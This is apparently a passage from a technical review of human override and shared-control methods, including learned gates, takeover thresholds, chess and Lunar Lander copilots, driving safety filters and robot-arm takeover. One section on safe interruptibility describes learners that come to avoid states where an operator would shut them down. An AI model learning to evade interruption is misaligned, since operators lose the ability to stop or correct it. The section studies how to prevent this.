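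A "yes" to the first question directly rewards the gate for having called. The comparisons train a reward model, which the gate uses to estimate the long-run outcome of choosing each controller. The learner gets a reward of −1 on the step before each call, as in RLIF, but it doesn't train on the person's actions, so it can't pick up their bad habits.

If no reward in the learned model is off by more than ε_r, the paper's first theorem gives

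$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) \;\ge\; \max\{J(\pi_{\text{human}}),\,J(\pi_{\text{learner}})\} - \frac{2\varepsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per step, the theorem allows a loss of up to 200 points, which is useless if returns can't exceed 100. A shorter argument gives a much tighter bound. The theorem assumes the gate is optimal under the learned rewards, so under those rewards it does at least as well as always choosing the person or always choosing the learner. Switching to the true rewards changes any policy's return by at most ε_r/(1−γ). This change can affect both the gate and the policy it is compared with, so the loss is at most 2ε_r/(1−γ), or 2 points in the example.

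The second theorem states that the trained learner, acting alone, achieves at least the person's return minus 4ε_r/(1−γ)². Its printed proof contains sign errors and ends with a positive number where the theorem has a negative one. The shorter argument also works here if the gate is the best possible one for the learner and the learner no longer triggers calls from it. The mixed policy is then the same as the learner's policy, so the learner's return is at most 2ε_r/(1−γ) below the person's. If calls continue, this argument doesn't cover the learner. Neither theorem accounts for a person who answers the questions wrongly.

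In tests with simulated people, the method scored an average of 94 in the hopper task, compared with 92 for RLIF, 118 in the walker, compared with 83, and 87 in the half-cheetah, compared with 16. Xue, An and Yan attribute RLIF's successes partly to its simulated experts, which use value functions to decide when to override, so their decisions carry information about the task's reward. RLIF did badly in the half-cheetah task, where those values were inaccurate. The gate's feedback in these tests also came from the task's reward and from value functions, so both methods had information about the reward.

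They then ran the driving task with students who hardly knew the simulator, adding random delays and changes of speed to make control harder. Each method below was trained for 20,000 steps. PVP is another method in which a person watches throughout.

| | Steps needing the person | Training cost | Test success | Test return | Test cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gating agent | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 264 | 5.8 |
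| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 170 | 3.9 |
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 175 | 6.1 |

The learner trained with the gating agent had more crashes and lane departures per trip than RLIF's, but it also had a higher return. Per 100 points of return, the two had almost the same number of crashes and lane departures, about 2.2 and 2.3. A success rate of 40% is still too low for a learner that has to drive alone.

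### A threshold that follows the student's progress

In Huang and colleagues' lane-changing method, published in June 2026, the teacher takes over when the safety cost exceeds a threshold. The cost is above zero when the car is less than 1.2 seconds from another vehicle, and it is 0.25 at 0.9 seconds.

After every epoch of 4,000 steps, the threshold changes by half the difference between a reference override rate and the recent one. With a reference of 5%, a recent rate of 1% raises the threshold by 0.02, and a recent rate of 15% lowers it by 0.05.

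The reference is the override rate that separates students that get more supervision from students that get less, so it is not a target in the usual sense. A rate above the reference lowers the threshold, which leads to even more overrides unless the student becomes safer. A rate below it raises the threshold and gives the student still more freedom. Huang and colleagues tried references of 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%. Safety costs ended up low with all four, and 5% gave the highest reward.

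The teacher also influences what the student learns. A penalty lowers each action's estimated value, and it is larger for actions the teacher is less likely to choose. The penalty grows while the student exceeds its safety limit and shrinks as the student gets safer. Early in training, it could therefore discourage a good action that the teacher seldom takes. A separate weighting gives less influence to recorded teacher actions that the student would be unlikely to choose.

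The teacher had learned in an easier simulated setting, where its only reward was for the distance it moved. In medium traffic, the results were:

| Policy | Reward | Safety cost | Crashes | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 30.4 | 0.25 | 1% | 18.8 |
| Student before training | 16.3 | 1.96 | 75% | 20.3 |
| Student after training | 47.3 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.8 |
| Student trained with EGPO | 44.6 | 0.60 | 3% | 20.7 |

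The trained student crashed in 6% of episodes when a fixed takeover setting replaced the moving threshold. On recorded traffic from a Los Angeles motorway, the full method's student crashed in 9% of episodes, and students of the other methods crashed in 10% to 39%. The other cars followed their recorded paths, so they couldn't react to the student's car.

The paper's bound on the mixed policy's return would apply to the student alone only when there are no overrides. The bound is loosest in that case, so it doesn't explain the trained student's success.

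### Interruptions that should leave no trace

All these methods treat an override as evidence of a mistake. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies overrides that the learner should not adapt to. In its example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important and earns a larger reward. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot may learn from these interruptions to stay indoors, even though going out was not a mistake.

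They call a learner safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the behaviour that would be best if no interruption ever happened again. Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. After each step, both of the standard rules they consider update an action's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, but they calculate that last value differently:

- Q-learning uses the highest-rated action in the next state, whatever the machine does there.
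- Sarsa uses the action that the machine actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with two actions, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, B earns 0.9 and keeps the machine in that state, while A earns 1 and leads to a second state. In the second state, A earns 1 again and B earns 0, but an operator may force the machine to take B.

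| Choice in the first state | Value if interruptions never happen | Value if the operator almost always interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 | at most 1 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 |
| B | 0.9 + ½ × 2 = 1.9 | 0.9 + ½ × 1.8 = 1.8 |

Q-learning approaches the values in the middle column and chooses A. Sarsa's estimates include the forced zeros, so it learns to choose B and avoid the state where the operator would interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and report that Sarsa is not but becomes so after a simple change. If the interruptions continue, however, B is the better choice, at 1.8 against 1.5 or less for A. Q-learning still chooses A because it learns the values the actions would have without interruptions.

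The proof requires the learner's data to record the forced action as the one taken. If the robot's log paired "carry a box" with the result "shut down", Q-learning would also learn that carrying boxes brings little reward.

It also requires the learner to try every action in every state repeatedly, which is impossible in a state where interruptions are certain. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the learner obey a press of the button only with probability θ, which rises towards 1 over time. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, with the learner choosing a random action with probability 1/√n when it isn't interrupted. The learner would then have a 10% chance of ignoring the button on the 100th visit and a 1% chance on the 10,000th.

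With two actions, the probability that the learner randomly tries a particular action on the nth visit without being interrupted is then 1/(2n). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the tries never stop, but the expected number in the first million visits is only about seven. The guarantee applies in the limit and puts no bound on how long the learner takes to get there. It also assumes a finite number of states, each of which the machine can always reach again, so it doesn't cover a robot that can break.

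A penalty for being overridden would make Q-learning avoid the operator too. If the agent loses 1 point on the step before an interruption and the operator almost always interrupts, choosing A in the first state earns 1 − 1 = 0 immediately and at most ½ × 2 = 1 afterwards. That is less than the 1.8 that B is still worth.

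## How have override rules worked with people?

In most trials, overrides improved people's performance, most clearly for those who did poorly alone. Skilled people gained less, and one very experienced robot operator preferred to work without assistance even though it made him faster. The trials were mostly short sessions with games, simulators or robot arms, so they can't show how people change after months of assistance.

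### Chess moves for players who make mistakes

Narayanan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a chess move for a human player. The first picks the move that the engine Stockfish rates best, which assumes near-perfect play afterwards. The second, Valuemax, picks the move with the highest estimated value if a player of the same strength continues the game. The estimates come from a neural network that takes the player's rating as input and predicts both the move such a player would make and how the game would probably end.

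They first simulated single overrides. They drew 100,000 positions from real online games at each of five ratings between 800 and 2400. They tried the move the human had played, the engine's move and the Valuemax move, and had the network play out the rest of the game 64 times with both sides at the player's rating. The Valuemax move won more often than the other two at every rating, though its lead over the engine's move fell from over 2 percentage points at rating 800 to about 0.3 at 2400.

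In a second set of simulations, the supervisor could step in throughout a game, whenever the estimated gain exceeded a threshold. The simulations included 2,560 games for each combination of method, threshold and rating. Valuemax did better than the engine's moves up to an override rate of 0.5 for players rated 800, but only up to 0.05 for players rated 2400. At higher rates the engine's moves did better. This makes sense when the supervisor makes every move, because the moves that follow are then the strong ones the engine's choices are based on, rather than the human ones Valuemax's are based on.

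Narayanan and colleagues also looked at where overrides happened when the override rate was about 5%. For players rated 800, positions with a badly exposed opposing king were about 19 percentage points more common among the overrides than elsewhere. This may be because weak players build an attack and then fail to find the checkmate. The pattern was much weaker at higher ratings.

These simulations favour Valuemax in one respect, because the network that rates the moves also simulates the human's later moves. If it wrongly predicts that players of a certain rating can handle a complicated attack, its simulated players will handle the attack too, so only games with real players can expose the mistake.

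### Twenty players and 600 games

Narayanan and colleagues therefore recruited 20 players from local chess clubs: seven rated 800 to 1600, six rated 1600 to 2000 and seven rated 2000 to 2400. Each played 30 games, ten with each type of move.

Detecting gaps as small as those in the first simulations would have taken tens of thousands of games, so the trial used positions chosen for a large predicted effect. In each one, the simulations put Valuemax at least 20 percentage points ahead of both the engine's move and the usual human choice. There were 20 such positions for each of the five ratings.

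The players also could not reject the move. Each game began from the position just after it, and the player continued against the network with three minutes on the clock and two seconds added for every move. The trial therefore tested the quality of an imposed move, regardless of whether players would have followed it as advice.

Below a rating of 2000, Valuemax did significantly better than both the engine's move and the human move. In the lowest group, the difference was more than 35 points, well above the 20 required for selection. In the highest group, Valuemax and the engine's move did equally well, although the simulations had predicted a gap of at least 20 points there too.

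Seven players each played ten games per method, which gives 70 games on each side of the comparison. The standard error of the difference is therefore up to about 8.5 points. A true gap of 20 points would probably have shown up in the highest group, but a gap of 5 could easily have been missed.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the network models strong players less well, and earlier chess research also found such players hard to model. The choice of positions may have contributed too. If the predicted gaps came from 64 simulated games per move, the estimated difference between two equally good moves has a standard error of up to about 9 points. Chance alone could then put Valuemax's move 20 points ahead of the engine's in up to about 1% of positions where the two moves are equally good. Real gaps of that size are probably rarer among strong players, so chance may account for a larger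 share of the positions selected for them.

The 35-point difference also applies only to the selected positions. In the simulations, Valuemax's advantage over the engine's move was 2.5 points or less at a random moment in an ordinary game.

### Selective overrides in Lunar Lander

The interventional assistance of McMahan and colleagues replaces a pilot's action with the copilot's only if an expert program assigns the copilot's action a higher value for every possible goal. Its theorem doesn't cover most pilots, so the experiments matter more than usual. They compare it with a copilot that is always active, which adds random noise to each of the pilot's commands and then uses a network trained on expert flights to turn the result into something an expert might do. Neither version of the copilot is given the pilot's intended landing site.

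The first tests used simulated pilots in the Lunar Lander game, with nine possible landing sites. One pilot was an expert. The other two switched between expert and bad flying. When flying badly, the "noisy" pilot acted at random and the "laggy" pilot kept repeating its previous action. The last column shows a copilot trained with a penalty for every override, as in the method of Tan and colleagues.

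| Simulated pilot | Alone | Constant copilot | Selective overrides | Penalty per override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy | 21% | 75% | 83% | 58% |
| Laggy | 61% | 92% | 100% | 76% |

The constant copilot made the expert worse, while selective overrides left the expert's success rate at 100%. The simpler network in the penalty method's copilot doesn't explain the method's lower scores. With selective overrides and the same simple type of network, the noisy pilot still landed in 83% of episodes, the laggy pilot in 96% and the expert in 99%.

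The difference was larger for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target anywhere in its range. With the constant copilot, none of the pilots hit any targets, probably because the copilot couldn't infer the target's exact position from their commands. With selective overrides, the expert still hit 18.8 targets per minute, and the noisy pilot improved from 1.6 to 3.3.

In a variant, the program didn't know which targets were possible and checked a sample of positions that the arm might reach next. The expert's rate then fell slightly, to 18.0. It fell by similar amounts when the targets were confined to a line or to one quarter of the range. These small losses are consistent with the theory, because the expert's values don't assume that the pilot will continue.

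Eight people who had never played Lunar Lander then flew the spacecraft with a game controller. Each flew 90 episodes alone, 90 with the constant copilot and 90 with selective overrides, and each episode lasted up to 30 seconds. They did not know which version was active.

| | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
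| Constant copilot | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Selective overrides | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The improvement in landings on target was significant at p < 0.01 against both alternatives. If the test used one score per person, a two-sided test on eight people can reach that level only if all eight improved. (The paper gives a standard error of 16.8 points for flying alone, which is impossible for eight success rates that average 14%, so the figure is probably a standard deviation.)

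Selective overrides led to more than twice as many crashes as the constant copilot. Over 100 flights, they would produce about 23.5 more landings on target and 4.6 more crashes. If the other outcomes count as zero, the constant copilot is therefore the better choice only when a crash is more than about five times as bad as a landing on target is good. The constant copilot avoided crashes partly by keeping the spacecraft in the air, and on nearly one flight in seven, time ran out before it landed.

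The overrides were most common at the start of a flight, when the game pushes the spacecraft in a random direction, and again near touchdown. At both moments, some actions are bad wherever the pilot wants to land. In between, the choice of action depends more on the landing site, so the rule overrides the pilot less often.

After each version, the participants rated from 1 to 5 how easy the task was, how much they felt in control and how much their inputs affected the flight. Selective overrides scored significantly higher than the constant copilot on all three questions, and about the same as flying alone on how much inputs affected the flight.

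All eight participants were beginners, so the trial doesn't show whether the rule would hold back a skilled person. The only evidence on this comes from the simulated experts, whose actions nearly always had the highest value by the rule's standard. A skilled person with a different style of flying could trigger more overrides.

### Stepping in late or early

A safety override can follow the same principle and intervene only when necessary. Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, tested such a "last-resort" filter with 83 people of varied skill in Assetto Corsa, a realistic car-racing simulator. The filter uses a safety value, which is the smallest safety margin the car would ever reach if the safest possible driving began now. As long as this value is positive, the driver has full control. When it reaches zero, the filter replaces the driver's steering, throttle and braking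 with its own until the value is positive again.

They compared it with a second filter that intervenes earlier but makes smaller corrections. It lets each action use up at most a fixed share of the remaining margin. With a margin of 10 and a share of a tenth, the margin must be at least 9 after the next step. If the driver's action would leave 9.5, it goes through unchanged. If it would leave 7, the filter finds the closest action that leaves 9, perhaps the same steering with a little more braking.

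Drivers with the gradual filter were safer and more satisfied than drivers with no filter, and they did not report less control or comfort. Compared with drivers using the last-resort filter, they felt more in control, more comfortable and more satisfied, and were at least as safe.

Drivers felt more in control with the gradual filter, even though it probably alters more of their commands than the last-resort filter does. The last-resort filter is less restrictive in theory, because it changes nothing until the last moment. A low override rate is therefore a poor substitute for asking people how much control they feel they have. An abrupt takeover ignores what the driver is trying to do and may catch her unprepared, a problem known in aviation and elsewhere as "automation surprise".

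### People who take over from a robot

The roles can also be reversed, with a robot's program as the base policy and a person as the supervisor. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a pretrained program that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Such programs often fail when objects are in unfamiliar places. In the "takeover" version of the method, the person overrides the robot completely by moving a joystick, and the robot resumes as soon as the person lets go.

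Two other versions blend the commands. One gives the person and the robot equal weight whenever the joystick moves. The other adjusts the weight to how well the two directions agree:

$$\text{robot's weight} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}},$$

where θ is the angle between the two commands. If both point the same way, the robot's weight is 99.8% and its more precise movement stands. If they are at right angles, each gets half. If they are opposite, the person gets 99.8%. The agreement rule therefore acts almost like an override when the person clearly objects.

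Fourteen people tried each version on two tasks in simulation, and thirteen of them also tried each version on two tasks with a real arm, which they watched through a webcam. The real-arm tasks included stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. Participants did not know which version was active. They rated their workload from 0 to 100 on a standard questionnaire.

| | Robot alone | Person alone | Takeover | Equal blend | Blend by agreement |
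|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Success with real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Time under human control, real arm | 0% | 100% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Workload, real arm | – | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

With the real arm, takeover succeeded far more often than either party alone. Choosing one party for each attempt could not have matched takeover's success rate, even with perfect foresight, because the two parties' separate rates add up to only 42.8%. The gain must come from changes of control within an attempt. A person could bring the arm to a position that the robot's program recognised, and the program could then finish the grasp. Comparing state values can produce the same kind of gain, but here the person judged when to take control and give it back.

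In simulation, people did better with takeover than alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). Equal blending did not improve performance. One simulated task required the person to oppose the robot's commands for a long time, and opposite commands largely cancel out when they are weighted equally.

How much help people needed to give depended on their skill. In another set of ten simulated tasks, the robot alone succeeded in 15.0% of attempts and an expert operator alone in 98.8%. With shared control the expert succeeded slightly less often, in 92.6% to 97.4% of attempts depending on the version, but gave commands on only 10.8% to 30.0% of steps. Successful attempts took 11 to 13 seconds instead of 46.

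Corrections had less room to help where the robot already performed well. In a simulated kitchen, the robot alone completed 19 of 30 five-task sequences. With human corrections on about 14% of steps, blended with the robot's actions according to how much the two agreed, it completed 23, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Faster, but not preferred

Zhou and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who had many years of experience controlling robots. He operated large joysticks and buttons with his shoulders. With the real arm, shared control reduced his completion times by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged. However, he rated his workload at 27.5 when he controlled the arm alone, compared with 36.7 with takeover and 40.0 or more with the blends. He ranked working alone first in simulation and with the real arm.

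Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to his expertise, and note that he had no training with the shared versions. They also cite a 2017 study in which some users preferred to keep control even if this lowered their performance. For these users, keeping control is part of the reward, but the supervisor's values leave it out. An override can then raise the measured return and still make the person worse off.

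Participants in a later comparison were also less enthusiastic about SAPS. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) had twelve people try its new method, SAPS, CASPER and ordinary remote control. Eight ranked SAPS last, and some complained that it "often resisted their inputs". Users complained that CASPER kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. Eleven of the twelve preferred the new method. Each team's method did well in its own trial, so the rankings probably depend on the tasks and settings the team chose. The complaint about resistance fits a blend better than a full takeover, because in a blend the robot's command continues to pull against the person's.

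### Professionals who can override an algorithm

Companies also let people override programs that set prices or manage stock. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe the errors that can occur without overrides. Pricing programs that followed competitors' prices once offered a textbook for $23 million, and priced thousands of other products at £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha write that most firms still allow overrides because managers may have information that the program lacks.

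It is hard to tell from ordinary business records whether such overrides help. Suppose a manager changes some of a program's prices, and the products with changed prices then earn an average of £90 each while the others earn £100. The overrides could still have helped if the manager picked products that were in trouble and would have earned only £80 at the program's prices.

An experiment can settle this by blocking overrides on randomly chosen products:

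| | Products the manager would change (20%) | Other products (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides allowed | £90 | £100 | £98 |
| Overrides blocked | £80 | £100 | £96 |

The power to override adds £2 per product. Since the manager uses it on a fifth of the products, each override adds £10 on average. This assumes that the power affects profit only through the overrides. If the manager spends so long on prices that other work suffers, the average would have to include that loss too.

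Kesavan and Kushwaha used a field experiment at a car spare parts retailer to study how merchants' power to override affects profit. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments at Zalando, a large European online retailer where algorithms price the vast majority of products and managers can overrule them.

An average effect does not show which overrides helped. In the example, half of the manager's changes might respond to news that the program lacks and gain £30 each, while the other half follow habit and lose £10 each. The average is still £10, but a firm that allowed only the first half would gain £3 per product instead of £2. To tell the two kinds of change apart, researchers need to record what the manager wanted to do, and why, even when they block the change. Stensrud and colleagues propose using doctors' intentions in the same way.

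In some professions, an override also prevents people from observing the outcome that would show whether it was right. If a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody can know whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Released defendants are a poor substitute because the judge may have released them for unrecorded reasons. Researchers need release decisions to vary for reasons unrelated to the defendant, as they do when cases are randomly assigned to strict and lenient judges.

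When a manager overrules a pricing program, the manager is the supervisor, so the relevant advantage in the theory is how much the manager's price gains over the program's price if the program sets all later prices. A price cut that raises this week's profit may have a negative advantage if competitors' programs react to it or customers learn to wait for the next one.

### Delay

The policy improvement theorem requires the base policy to respond the same way to a given state whether or not there have been overrides. People depart from this in several ways, the simplest of which is reacting late.

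Suppose a driver reacts to what she saw 0.3 seconds ago. At 30 metres per second, the car has moved 9 metres since then. She and the software both detect an obstacle, and the software steers left first. She starts steering left before she feels the car turn, and her steering takes effect just after the software has handed back control. The car turns twice as far as intended. The software had predicted that she would see the car already turning and hold the wheel straight.

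The theorem still holds with delay, but "the state" has to include the last 0.3 seconds of what the driver saw and did, because her next command depends on it. Values learned without that history average over situations in which she will behave differently.

When the simulated expert pilot lagged, repeating its previous action for spells at a time, its landings in Lunar Lander fell from 100% to 61% and its crash rate rose from 0 to 39%. With the robot arm, the expert's hits fell from 18.8 to 8.5 per minute, but a late movement mostly postponed a hit. The same delay is therefore more dangerous in a task where one mistake ends the episode.

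Programs can react late too. In Zhou and colleagues' trial with the real arm, commands reached the robot in only about 15 milliseconds. But the robot's program planned eight movements at a time, at 15 movements per second, so it could still be following a plan that was half a second old. If the person had moved the arm in the meantime, the rest of the plan might no longer fit the arm's new position.

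### Lapses of attention

A lapse usually lasts for more than one step, so one mistake makes another more likely. A supervisor based only on the person's average behaviour will underestimate that risk when it steps in, because it steps in mainly after a mistake.

Suppose an override starts a manoeuvre that the driver has to finish. The override is worth 10 if she is attentive and 0 if she isn't, while leaving her mistaken action in place is worth 4. She is attentive 80% of the time, so the software calculates the override's value as 8 and overrides her. But she makes this mistake on 5% of occasions when she is attentive and on 60% when she isn't.

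| | Share of occasions | Makes the mistake | Share of all occasions with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Inattentive | 20% | 60% | 12% |

The mistake occurs on 16% of occasions, and she is attentive on only a quarter of those. Overriding her then is therefore worth 2.5, less than the 4 from leaving her alone. As with the delivery driver's turn, a gate that used her action as evidence would do better, because it would reject the override or choose one that doesn't depend on her next move.

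McMahan and colleagues built lapses of this kind into their noisy and laggy pilots, using a switch that stays on for a while once triggered. Overrides were more common while the switch was on than during expert flying. In their method, the copilot can step in again at the next moment if the pilot is still acting badly, but a supervisor with only one override left could not rely on doing so.

### Reliance on assistance

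The assistance itself may cause the largest change, if people take less care because they expect the software to correct their mistakes. Suppose a driver alone fails to brake in time on 5% of the occasions when she needs to, and the software catches 80% of her failures. If she drives as before, 1% of the occasions still go wrong. If she comes to rely on the software and fails to brake in time on 30%, then 6% go wrong, which is more than without the software. The software reduces the total only if her own failure rate stays below 25%.

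The override rule still satisfies its guarantee in a sense, because at every stage the driver does better with the software than she would if someone switched it off and she kept driving as carelessly as she does now. But the designer wanted to protect the driver as she originally was, when she failed on 5% of occasions without the software. Comparing her assisted and unassisted driving on the same day would show a large benefit, 6% against 30%, and conceal that she now fails more often with the software than she originally did without it.

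Experiments also face the opposite problem, because people get better with practice. McMahan and colleagues alternated blocks of flying alone with blocks of assisted flying. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) also alternated between unassisted and assisted control for sixteen people who assembled small parts with a robot arm. Alternating spreads the effects of practice over both conditions, but habits people form with assistance can carry over to the attempts without it.

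*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) avoids this by giving each type of assistance to a separate group, because improvement after manual practice is hard to tell apart from the robot's help. This makes the comparison less precise, since each of the three groups had ten people and skill can differ widely between groups that small.

Neither design measures reliance. To do so, researchers would have to test people without assistance before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with people who practised alone for equally long. The trials in chess, Lunar Lander and SAPS did not do this. Some of the needed data exist for Lunar Lander, because everyone flew alone in three separate blocks with assisted flying in between, but the published results average the three blocks together.

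Reliance could also keep people from learning. Narayanan and colleagues warn that a rule that always chooses the most immediately helpful move may steer players away from the positions they would learn most from. Tan and colleagues mention staff training as a case where the program should gradually withdraw its help. In such cases, the harm from an override appears only in later games or weeks, so a value function trained on the outcome of the present task can't include it.

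Training a supervisor raises the same issue before anyone uses it, because training usually requires a stand-in for the person. Sha and colleagues trained a copilot that adds small corrections to the person's commands instead of replacing them. They built their stand-in from less than five minutes of recorded commands. At each moment, it looks up the most similar recorded commands and replays a short stretch of one of them. They chose this method because networks trained to imitate a person tend to behave erratically once the copilot has moved the robot into situations that the recordings don't cover. The copilot made twelve beginners more successful and four experienced operators faster.

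The method assumes that people give the same kinds of commands with and without assistance. That seems to have been close enough to true for one session. But people who learn to depend on a copilot can become careless, and a stand-in that replays unassisted commands can't reproduce this change, so the copilot isn't trained to handle it.
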